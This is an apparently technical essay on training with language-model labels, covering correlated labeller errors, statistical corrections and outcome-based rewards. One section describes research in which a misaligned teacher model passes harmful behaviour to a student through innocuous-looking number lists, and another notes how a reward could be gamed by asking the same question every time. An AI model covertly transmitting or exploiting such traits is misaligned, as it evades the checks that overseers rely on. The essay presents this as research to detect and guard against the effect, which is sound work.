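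One cause of systematic errors may be that models respond to keywords. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues describe models that label any classroom question starting with "Why" as pressing the student for reasoning. A model labelling a shop's customer messages could likewise mark a refund whenever a customer mentions money. The researchers had models explain 30,300 labels, then trained a classifier that identified most of the wrong labels from the explanations alone. Explanations for wrong labels were about five times as likely as those for correct labels to contain words such as "might" and "could". A model's explanation may not reveal what caused its label, but it can still help a developer decide which labels to review.

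If the logged event rarely follows a label, the model may be overusing that category. This check works only for actions that agents usually take when a customer needs them, such as account look-ups.

Opinions held by a minority can disappear from the labels. Suppose 60 of 100 customers would read a reply as friendly and 40 as condescending. A labeller that always picks the majority reading will mark the reply as friendly every time, so the data won't show that 40 customers would disagree. Readings may also differ between social groups. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) cites earlier work in which judgements of toxic language varied with the annotators' racial identity.

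A panel of models may not restore the missing views, because models agree with each other more than people do. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, while at least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179. On any other pair, nine people chosen at random would all agree at most $0.8^9 + 0.2^9$, or 13%, of the time. Even if the nine people always agreed on those 179 pairs, they would be unanimous on at most about 290 of the 1,000, and probably far fewer. Some human disagreement comes from carelessness, but the models' labels leave out genuine differences too.

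An average outcome can hide poor results for particular groups. If 90% of customers are satisfied with a reply, the label "helpful" looks right, even if most of the dissatisfied customers are older or write in a second language. To detect this, the developer has to compare outcomes by group, which is possible only if the data record each customer's group.

### When models share a mistake

Many developers use a second model to check the first, hoping it will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On another leaderboard with more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared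 with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this overlap doesn't reflect a shared flaw. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. The answer key may also contain mistakes, and two good models that both give the right answer will then appear to share an error. This could partly explain why overlap rises with accuracy.

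Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much correlation matters. If two models are wrong on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of yes-or-no labels, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both are wrong on a share

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models are each wrong on 20% of labels and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% and both are right on 64%, so about 6% of the labels they agree on are wrong. With a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli measured, both are wrong on 10% and both are right on 70%, so about 13% of the agreed labels are wrong. Keeping only the agreed labels then cuts the error rate by about a third, compared with 70% if the errors were independent.

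Adding more models helps less and less when their errors are correlated. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones under Hossain and colleagues' formula for the effective number of judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs, while its best model alone was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

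Some of these errors may be defensible minority answers. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided only as much information as 2.7 independent models would.

Choosing a second model from another company also does little to reduce shared errors, and the second model's accuracy matters at least as much as who built it. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models, using simple classifiers that infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Yet both models accepted 8.9% of false statements when they came from different families, against 9.8% when they came from the same one. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families than within them.

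The same paper describes a way to find some shared errors without observing an outcome. The developer asks each model, in separate requests, whether a refund is possible at turn 9 and whether a refund is *not yet* possible at turn 9. If two models say yes to both questions, they must both be wrong on the same one. Such checks caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. They miss every case in which both models consistently give the wrong answer. An observed outcome can expose those cases because no model produced it.

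### Checking its own labels or another model's

*AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a tutoring study first released in November 2025, found that models did better at checking their own labels than a second model did, even though a second model should be less likely to share the first one's errors. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 sorted 1,881 messages from online mathematics lessons into eleven kinds of teaching move, such as giving a hint or correcting an error. In one condition, each model then compared its own label with the definitions and either kept or changed it. In another, a different model did this after reading the first model's label and reasons.

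| Condition | Average kappa with the reference labels |
|---|---:|
| No check | 0.32 |
| Check by the same model | 0.64 |
| Check by another model | 0.44 |

When a second model checked the labels, the effect depended on the pair of models. Gemini often improved Claude's labels, while some other pairings lowered agreement for certain categories, perhaps because the checking model applied the definitions more strictly. A self-check probably works by giving the model another chance to apply the definitions, so it can correct slips but not errors caused by consistently misunderstanding a definition.

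The size of these gains is hard to trust because the reference labels came partly from Gemini. One researcher and Gemini each labelled every message, and any label they agreed on became the reference. A reviewer decided the remaining 501 cases without knowing which label came from the model, and chose Gemini's label in 53% of them. The reference therefore matches Gemini's original labels on about 88% of messages, slightly more than it matches the researcher's. If the models share errors with Gemini, some of those errors are in the reference, and a check that leads a model to repeat them is counted as an improvement.

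Gemini's unchecked labels in the experiment also agreed surprisingly poorly with a reference that Gemini had helped to create. The prompts must have differed considerably, so part of the gain from self-checking may only make up for a weaker first prompt. (The average of 0.64 also doesn't fit the paper's other figures of 0.77 for Gemini, 0.73 for GPT-5 and more than 0.60 for Claude, which would average at least 0.70.) Self-checking takes little effort to try, but a developer should measure the benefit against labels or outcomes that no model helped to produce.

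### What the student inherits

A student model learns whatever is predictable in the labels it trains on. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so the student can end up more accurate than its labels, but it will learn mistakes that are systematic. For example, if the oracle model marks refunds as ready too early whenever a customer is angry, anger helps predict the label, so the student will learn to use it, and more labels will make that pattern easier to learn.

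A model trained on another model's labels can apparently avoid some of that model's mistakes because of what it has already learned. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones in 180 runs, and the stronger models gained more on tasks where they differed more from the weaker ones. This protection may weaken as models become more alike.

A model can also inherit a trait from the model that made its training data, even when nothing in that data looks wrong. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

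Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher model to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had it generate lists of numbers and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

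The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the lists probably don't contain a hidden message that any model could learn from. The paper also explains the effect mathematically. If two models start from the same internal settings, a small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves its settings towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

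Checking labels one by one would not catch this. Each list of numbers is valid on its own, and in the shop, every refund label could match the log while the student still picked up an unrelated trait. It isn't clear how strong the effect would be for ordinary labels. A form with a few fixed options leaves the teacher much less freedom than a list of numbers, and in the leakage experiment, verdicts carried less than whole answers did. A developer can reduce the risk by using a teacher and a student from different base models, and should test the trained student's behavior as well as check the labels.

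### Where model labels do well

Human labels are not necessarily better. Xu and colleagues review studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers on fairly objective tasks, such as finding names in a text. Models were less reliable on subjective tasks, such as judging psychological states. Matching crowd workers can also be a low standard. On the tasks Cheng and colleagues studied, experts agreed with each other more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4 on kappa.

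Better instructions can remove a good deal of error. When Cheng and colleagues revised their labelling guidelines over several rounds, agreement between models and people rose by 0.1 to 0.5 on kappa across six tasks. They also sent a model's lowest-confidence labels to other models, which improved the results on some tasks but had no effect on at least one, so this step needs testing on each task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also had mixed effects. It made Kohli's judges more alike, but in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* it cut the share of wrong answers among GPT-4.1-mini's most consistent ones from 39% to 28%.

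Newer judges are also often much better. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o (2024) and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). A developer who relies on bias figures from 2024 may be correcting for a problem the current labeller no longer has and overlooking its actual problems.

### Which outcomes expose which errors

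| Systematic error | What could expose it | What would leave it hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for its own or related answers | Repeat contacts, compared between chatbots with the same labels | Immediate thanks, if customers like the same style |
| Preference leakage | Recorded actions or test results | A test set with the teacher's own labels |
| Order effects | Swapping the order; no outcome needed | Repeating the test in the same order |
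| Preference for length | Whether the customer's problem was solved | Reading time |
| Prompt wording | Agreement with the log for each wording | Outcomes already used to choose the wording |
| Overused category | How often the event follows the label | Events that are rare even when appropriate |
| Missing minority opinions | Outcomes for each group of users | An average over all users |
| Mistakes that models share | Any outcome that no model produced | Agreement with another model |
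| Subliminal traits | Tests of the trained student's behaviour | Checks of individual labels |
| Outcome bias | Sound decisions that ended badly | Agreement with the outcome the labeller saw |
| Overlooked user corrections | A person's review of the corrected answer | A judge that sees only the original request |
| Compressed time estimates | Logged hours | Rank correlation alone |

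## How can a few observed outcomes correct many model labels?

Developers and researchers often use labels to answer questions such as how many conversations succeed or whether angry customers wait longer for a refund. If the labels are systematically wrong, the answers can be wrong too. Collecting the outcomes that would reveal this may take a lot of work, because someone has to phone the customer or review the case by hand. But a few hundred outcomes can correct an estimate based on thousands of labels, as long as the developer picks the cases to check at random.

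### How often labelling errors change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies and had 18 language models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with both human and model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

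| Model | Found a difference that human labels did not show | Missed a difference that human labels showed | Reversed its direction | Overall risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Accurate labels did not guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, a set of labels with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

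Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Conclusions were judged by whether human labels gave a statistically significant result, so a few changed labels can turn a borderline "yes" into a "no". Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold, but they also occurred far from it, and an effect in the reverse direction is hard to dismiss as a borderline case.

Someone who wanted a particular result could almost always get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

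These models date from 2024 and 2025, but later work suggests that the problem remains. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 versions of the task. Median kappa was 0.91 when the same version was repeated, but fell to 0.76 when the version changed. The choice of model and version made the variance of the estimated share of such tweets 77 to 111 times as large as sampling error alone would. A margin of error that included this variation would be roughly nine to eleven times as wide as the usual one.

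*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) repeats analyses from three earlier studies and finds that the choice of model affects the results unpredictably. In one of them, labels from generative models reversed the direction of an effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that choosing a model also means choosing its pattern of errors.

### Subtracting the average error

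*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a correction that makes no assumptions about how the labelling model errs. It needs a small sample of cases with *trusted labels*, taken from a measured outcome or careful human review. The developer averages the model labels over all cases, then adds the average difference in the sample, calculated as trusted label minus model label.

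Suppose a shop has 10,000 conversations, and the oracle model labels 30% of them as successful. The shop picks 500 at random and finds out whether each customer's problem was solved.

| | Problem solved | Problem not solved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Label "successful" | 115 | 45 | 160 |
| Label "unsuccessful" | 15 | 325 | 340 |
| Total | 130 | 370 | 500 |

In this sample, the labels put the success rate at 32%, but the outcomes put it at 26%. With $f_i$ for the label of conversation $i$, $Y_i$ for its outcome, $N$ for the number of conversations and $n$ for the number checked, the corrected estimate is

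$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{checked}} (Y_i - f_i) = 0.30 + (0.26 - 0.32) = 0.24.$$

The answer is 24%, lower than the 26% from the outcomes alone, because the sample contains slightly too many conversations labelled successful (32% instead of 30%). Those conversations succeed more often than the rest, so the sample probably contains too many successes as well.

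The uncertainty comes mostly from the gaps. A gap is −1 for each of the 45 false positives, +1 for each of the 15 false negatives, and 0 otherwise. Their variance is 60/500 − 0.06², or 0.116, and the variance of the labels is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.116}{500} + \frac{0.21}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.016.$$

(Angelopoulos and colleagues derive this for a checked sample that is separate from the other cases. Here the sample is 5% of the total, so the overlap makes little difference.)

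| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 10,000 labels, uncorrected | 30% | 0.5 points | 29.1–30.9% |
| 500 outcomes alone | 26% | 2.0 points | 22.2–29.8% |
| Labels corrected with the outcomes | 24% | 1.6 points | 20.9–27.1% |

The estimate from uncorrected labels has the narrowest interval, but that interval accounts only for chance, not for labelling errors. The shop would have to check about 760 conversations instead of 500 to match the corrected estimate's precision using outcomes alone.

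### When the labels add noise

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the correction narrows the interval when the labels are informative. Poor labels can widen it. In the invented refund example with 100 turns, the labels were wrong on 9% of turns, while refunds followed only 5%. The gaps between label and outcome vary more than the outcomes, so the corrected interval would be about 37% wider than one from the outcomes alone. This can easily happen with rare events, because even a fairly accurate labeller may make more errors than there are events.

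*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the labels a weight $\lambda$, which the method estimates from the data. For an average, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{checked}} + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{checked}}).$$

A weight of 0 ignores the labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. For the 10,000 conversations, the best weight is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 24.7% with a standard error of 1.4 points. Matching that precision without labels would take about 980 outcomes. For the refund labels, the best weight is only about 0.2. The interval is then 4% narrower than with outcomes alone, whereas the original method made it wider.

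### Checking some cases more often than others

A developer may want to check more conversations with angry customers, perhaps because the labels seem less reliable there. A plain average of the gaps would then give those conversations too much influence. *Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, allows for unequal sampling. It replaces each label with a corrected value:

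$$\tilde Y_i = f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - f_i).$$

$R_i$ is 1 if the developer checked case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability with which the developer selected it. For an unchecked case, the corrected value is the label. For a checked case, the gap is multiplied by $1/\pi_i$, because the case also represents similar cases that nobody checked.

Suppose the oracle model wrongly labels four angry customers' conversations as successful, and the developer checks one in four. The three unchecked conversations keep the value 1, and the checked one gets 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3. The four values add up to 0, which is the true number of successes. In practice the sample won't always include exactly one of the four, but the calculation is right on average, however wrong the labels are.

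In the full method, Egami and colleagues train a small statistical model on the checked cases, and $f_i$ is its prediction based on the label and other details. To prevent the model from memorising outcomes, they divide the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

The corrected values can also replace the labels in a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with other features of a case. If the oracle model marks refunds as ready too early for angry customers, the checks on those customers reveal the error, and the correction removes the false difference in waiting time, apart from sampling error. Without a correction, even good labels can give misleading results. In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

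They also tried the method on 17 existing labelling tasks, with 100 trusted labels for each. For misinformation, a model with 77.6% accuracy misjudged the share of such texts by 9 points. The correction removed almost all of this bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 trusted labels alone. For toxic language, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the model's labels and 5.0 without them. The model in that test is old, but for any labeller, better labels should make the estimate more precise, while poor ones should add little.

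### Why volunteered ratings don't work

The central condition is that the developer knows each case's probability of selection and that none is zero. Ratings that customers volunteer don't meet this condition, because customers decide whether to give them, and that decision may depend on the outcome the developer wants to measure.

Suppose 24% of the 10,000 conversations are successful and the labeller makes errors at the same rates as before. Satisfied customers leave a rating 2% of the time and dissatisfied ones 8% of the time. The shop gets 656 ratings, more than the 500 outcomes in the random sample, but only 48 are from satisfied customers. Among the raters, about 17.7% of labels and 7.3% of ratings are positive. The gap is 10.4 points, so the "corrected" estimate is about 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 23%. The true rate of 24% lies outside this interval, and more ratings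 of the same kind wouldn't fix the error.

To weight the ratings correctly, the shop would need to know the 2% and the 8%, which it can't learn from the ratings alone. Even then, no weight can represent customers who never rate anything. Outcomes that exist only when an agent acted have the same flaw, as the bail example showed. It's better to draw a random sample of customers and try hard to reach each one, though some still won't answer.

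Late outcomes can cause a similar problem. If the shop counts a conversation as successful when the customer doesn't contact support again within 30 days, last week's conversations have no outcome yet. A correction based on last month's conversations is valid for last week's only if the labeller's errors have stayed the same. A new return policy or a new version of the oracle model could easily change those errors.

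### Correcting without trusted labels

When there are no trusted labels, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses three or more imperfect sources instead, such as different language models. Three yes-or-no labellers can produce eight patterns of answers, and the shares of those patterns provide seven independent numbers. That is just enough to work out seven unknowns: the true share of successes and two error rates for each labeller.

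Once the error rates are available, a label $X$ can be turned into a value that is right on average:

$$M = \frac{X - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

TPR is the share of real successes that the labeller marks as successful, and FPR is the share of failures it marks as successful. In the shop's sample, these rates are 115/130 and 45/370, so a label of "successful" counts as 1.15 and a label of "unsuccessful" as −0.16. Averaging these values over all 10,000 labels gives a success rate of 23.4%. The shop needed outcomes to learn these error rates, whereas Egami and Shin infer them from how often the labellers agree. They combine the values from several labellers so that small mistakes in the estimated rates largely cancel out.

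The method assumes that the labellers' errors are independent once it accounts for the true answer and the observed features of the text. If long messages confuse every model, for example, the method can adjust for length, but it can't correct a shared misunderstanding that no observed feature captures. This assumption is hard to meet because models often share errors.

Egami and Shin tested the method on 1,412 online complaints in China, asking whether officials were less likely to report a complaint to higher authorities if it accused prefecture officials of wrongdoing. The estimated effect was −1.04 with expert labels, between −1.87 and −0.39 with labels from single models, and −0.84 with the new method, which used no expert labels. Over 500 resamples of the data, the new method's 95% intervals contained the expert result 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for single models and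 98% for design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels. The new method combined labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families, but two of these three belong to the same family, so a more varied set might do better.

With four or more labellers, a developer can check whether different groups of three lead to the same result. If they don't, the assumption has failed, but agreement doesn't prove it true, because all the groups could share the same mistake. Egami and Shin also suggest including human annotators, even inaccurate ones, because people's errors may differ from those of models. Egami and Shin prefer trusted labels when a developer can get them and has reason to doubt the assumption.

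Repeated answers from one model are a weaker substitute. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) had each of seven open models judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the ten judgements contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

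A standard *latent-class model* estimates the true answers and the error rates together, assuming that repeated judgements are independent. When a language model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the method therefore counts this consistency as accuracy. The method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true rate.

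Zhang and Martinez add a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgements, which requires at least five judgements per item. On the balanced part of the benchmark, the new intervals contained the true rate of wrong acceptance 90% of the time, but they were on average 53 percentage points wide, often too wide to be informative. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75, which is within the range they measured for real models, the method still estimated the total error rate at about 0.15 when it was actually 0.25. The method also assumes that the labeller accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, which wasn't true in seven of the 42 cases.

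*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) proposes a check that needs neither outcomes nor several labellers. A language model writes new texts from a label, and the label passes if these texts are similar enough to the original text. Two further tests check whether the model recovers the label from its own texts and whether different labels lead to clearly different texts. A model that consistently swapped "positive" and "negative" in both directions would still pass, though Hansen considers this unlikely. The larger problem for the shop is that the check uses only the text, so a polite conversation labelled "successful" could pass even if the refund never arrived.

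### Is it worth using the labels at all?

The simplest option for a developer who has trusted labels for a sample is to analyse only those. This was often the best choice in Baumann and colleagues' experiments. With 100 human labels and no model labels, they found a false difference about 10% of the time. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining cases raised this rate to 30–38%. Correcting for the model's errors lowered it again, but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

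This is consistent with the theory. A correction with a well-chosen weight should do at least as well as the trusted labels alone, but that guarantee is for large samples. With only 100 checks, the method has to estimate the weight or train its prediction model on very little data, which adds error.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, report better results with newer models. They also tested whether keeping the probabilities behind a label helps. The labeller might record 55% for hate speech and 45% for the alternatives, instead of just "hate speech". If the correct answer turns out to be something else, the gap between the label and the answer is 0.55 instead of 1, and smaller gaps make the correction more precise. The table gives the typical error of their regression results, in percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the labeller.

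| Method | Hate speech, 300 human labels | Protest events, 450 human labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Model labels, uncorrected | 5.51 | 3.47 |
| Prediction-powered correction, labels | 5.67 | 5.34 |
| Prediction-powered correction, probabilities | 4.84 | 4.38 |
| Design-based supervised learning, labels | 4.81 | 4.26 |
| Design-based supervised learning, probabilities | 4.66 | 4.09 |

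Across three models and three datasets, using probabilities instead of plain labels reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% with a prediction-powered correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% with design-based supervised learning. In two of the datasets, a developer using the second method could have reached the same precision with about 6% to 12% fewer human labels. The reductions for hate speech were smaller and less consistent. Keeping the probabilities takes almost no effort, but they don't replace human labels, because without a correction they beat plain labels in only five of nine comparisons.

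The results in the table also show why the weight in *PPI++* matters. Without it, the correction with plain labels did slightly worse than human labels alone on both datasets. Design-based supervised learning, which learns how much to rely on the labels, did better.

For protest events, however, the uncorrected labels came closest. Checking only a few hundred cases adds sampling error, which can outweigh the bias the correction removes when the labels are already good. But a developer can't know that the bias is small without checking some outcomes. On a third dataset, about opinion in news articles, design-based supervised learning reduced the error of Qwen3-32B's labels from 12.3 points to 11.5. More checks would also reduce the error of the corrected estimate, but not the bias of the uncorrected one.

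### Errors that the correction leaves in place

These methods correct averages and regression results, not individual labels. In the shop, the correction lowers the estimated success rate from 30% to 24% but leaves the 10,000 labels unchanged. Judging by the checked sample, about 840 of the 3,000 "successful" labels and 310 of the 7,000 "unsuccessful" ones are wrong. The correction doesn't identify which ones, so a model trained on the full set would still learn from them. The corrected values can't replace the labels, because a value of −3 isn't a usable label for a conversation.

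Adding trusted labels doesn't necessarily improve the remaining labels. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true answer for 10% of items, the error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 points in the cases where their model's main assumption held. But their method got no better at identifying which of the remaining answers were correct. They chose the revealed items to match the true proportions, so a random sample would have reduced the error somewhat less.

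The corrected estimate also carries over every flaw in the outcome measure. If the shop's records miss a tenth of the solved problems and contain no other errors, a corrected estimate of 24% means the true rate is nearer 27%. Checking more conversations against the same records won't reveal the missing cases. It helps to have a person examine some of the outcomes, especially those that contradict the labels.

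### How many cases to check, and which ones

The number of checks depends on how often the labels are wrong and how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of error $m$ at the 95% level, the developer needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2 s^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the gaps. For yes-or-no labels this is never more than the share of wrong labels, which makes a safe value for planning. If 12% of labels are wrong, a margin of 3 points takes about 510 checks and a margin of 2 points about 1,150. The size of the full dataset hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

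A pilot of 100 cases gives a first estimate of the error rate, but this estimate can be misleading if errors are rare. With an error rate of 1%, 100 checks have a 37% chance of finding no errors. By the formula, no further checks would then be needed. It's sensible to keep checking until the sample contains at least ten or so errors.

Fang and colleagues advise keeping the trusted sample separate from the examples in the prompt and from any training data. It should also be separate from the cases used to choose a prompt, since a prompt that fits the 500 checked conversations by chance would make the correction too small.

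They also recommend balancing the sample across categories. The shop could check 250 conversations labelled successful and 250 labelled unsuccessful, which would lower the standard error to about 1.2 points, but only if the shop weights the results. At the error rates above, 38% of the checked conversations would be successful, because half the sample is labelled successful, compared with 30% of all conversations. Weighting the two groups by their real shares, 30% and 70%, gives an estimate of 24.7%.

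If a developer checks only the labels the model is least confident about, the confident labels have no chance of selection, and no correction can detect mistakes among them. Confidence-Driven Inference, one method that Baumann and colleagues tested, concentrates on likely errors but mixes in 10% random sampling, so every case has some chance of a check.

Comparing groups of customers takes more planning. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations involve angry customers, and the gaps vary as much for angry customers as for the others. A simple random sample of 500 would include only about 50 of those 1,000 conversations. The table gives the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for these particular 10,000 conversations.

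| Estimate | 50 angry, 450 others | 250 angry, 250 others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success rate, angry customers | ±9.2 | ±3.7 |
| Success rate, other customers | ±3.1 | ±4.2 |
| Difference between the groups | ±9.7 | ±5.6 |
| Success rate, all customers | ±2.9 | ±3.8 |

Checking the same number of conversations in each group is much better for comparing the groups, but slightly worse for estimating the overall rate. The shop has to choose the groups before it draws the sample, and it can have only a few. Ten groups of 1,000 conversations would get 50 checks each, so each group's rate would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

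## Does training on outcome-checked labels make better systems?

An agent trains on individual labels, and correcting an average doesn't change them. Developers can use later events to improve those labels. Learn-to-Ask, a method from Alibaba, makes its labels from what happened later in the conversation. ProActor, a system Ding and colleagues built from the shop chats, keeps only the chats whose labels agree well enough with the log.

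### Learning from what the pharmacist found out

In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that asks customers about their symptoms before it recommends an over-the-counter medicine. They used 2,000 real conversations with pharmacists, typically three to five turns long, and kept 400 for testing.

They cut each conversation at every turn and gave both parts to a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which listed the important facts that the customer revealed only after the cut. In the paper's example, a customer has a cold and a bad cough. The pharmacist then learns that the customer has no fever and is coughing up yellow phlegm, so the targets at the customer's opening message are fever, type of cough and colour of phlegm. If the list is empty or the conversation is over, the target is to stop.

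The order of the list doesn't matter. Another pharmacist might ask about the cough before the fever. Training a model to copy the next sentence would penalize it for doing the same, but Learn-to-Ask gives full marks for either question.

Wei and colleagues leave some facts out of the reward. Pharmacists ask many customers about pregnancy and allergies, so an assistant could collect rewards by asking about them every time. They suggest removing any fact that appears in more than, say, 80% of a sample of conversations. This removes the incentive to ask every time, but the assistant then earns nothing for asking about an allergy, which may be the most important question. They propose penalizing the assistant for ending a conversation without asking such a question, but leave this for future work.

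### How the reward works

During training, the assistant reads the conversation up to the cut and writes the next message. A grader, also Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compares the message with the targets. The reward is

$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a) + \Omega.$$

$R_s$ is 1 if the assistant continues or stops as the target requires, and 0 otherwise. $R_a$ is 1 for a question directly about a listed fact, 0.5 for a closely related question and 0 for an irrelevant one. $\Omega$ rewards the format: 1 point for asking exactly one question, 0.5 for two and 0 for more, and only if the decision to continue was right. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the question. The published averages fit a $\beta$ of 2, which gives these rewards for replies to the customer with the cough (the replies are invented):

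| Assistant's next message | $R_s$ | $R_a$ | $\Omega$ | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Do you have a fever?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "Does your throat hurt?" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| "Do you have a fever, do you smoke, and how old are you?" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| "Which pharmacy do you usually go to?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stops asking | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Because the formula multiplies by $R_s$, a good question gets no reward once the pharmacist has heard enough. Wei and colleagues say multiplying works slightly but consistently better than adding the two parts. In their table, multiplying gives a higher total reward for the smaller of their two models (3.27 against 3.20) but a lower one for the larger model (3.15 against 3.19).

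### Calibrating the prompts

If the extractor or the grader makes errors in interpreting conversations, the assistant learns them. To reduce this risk, Wei and colleagues calibrate both prompts against small, human-checked sets. A language model rewrites the prompt in several ways, the pipeline runs every version, and the version whose output best agrees with the human answers goes into the next round. Agreement means overlap with human-listed facts for the extractor, and a small squared difference from human scores for the grader. In the live service, experts review ambiguous cases and add them to these sets.

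This is a sensible use of trusted labels, but the paper doesn't report how closely the final prompts matched them. The researchers also tuned the assistant's own prompt to earn more reward. Thirty rounds of tuning raised the average reward on 100 calibration examples from 2.69 to 3.07. After training, the tuned prompt no longer had an advantage, as the 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.21 with it and 3.27 with the handwritten prompt.

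### Results on recorded conversations

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. "On target" is the share of questions that received full marks. "Stops correctly" is the share of turns on which the assistant stopped, counting only turns when there was nothing left to ask.

| Training | On target | Stops correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Copying the pharmacist's next message | 0.08 | 0.74 |
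| Preferring the pharmacist's message to an irrelevant one | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Learn-to-Ask | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Learn-to-Ask without the stopping reward | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Learn-to-Ask without the question reward | 0.19 | 0.87 |

The untrained model almost never stopped, so the rise from 0.16 to 0.93 is a real change in behaviour. But a model can learn much of this by copying. With 32 billion parameters, the copying model stopped correctly 87% of the time, compared with 88% for Learn-to-Ask.

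The improvement in questions, from 0.13 to 0.41, is harder to judge because the same kind of model extracted the targets and graded the questions in both training and testing. Learn-to-Ask trained the assistant to score well with this grader, while the copying model had no such training. It would help to know how the pharmacists' own questions score with this grader, since 0.41 is close to expert level if they are on target half the time but far below it if they nearly always are.

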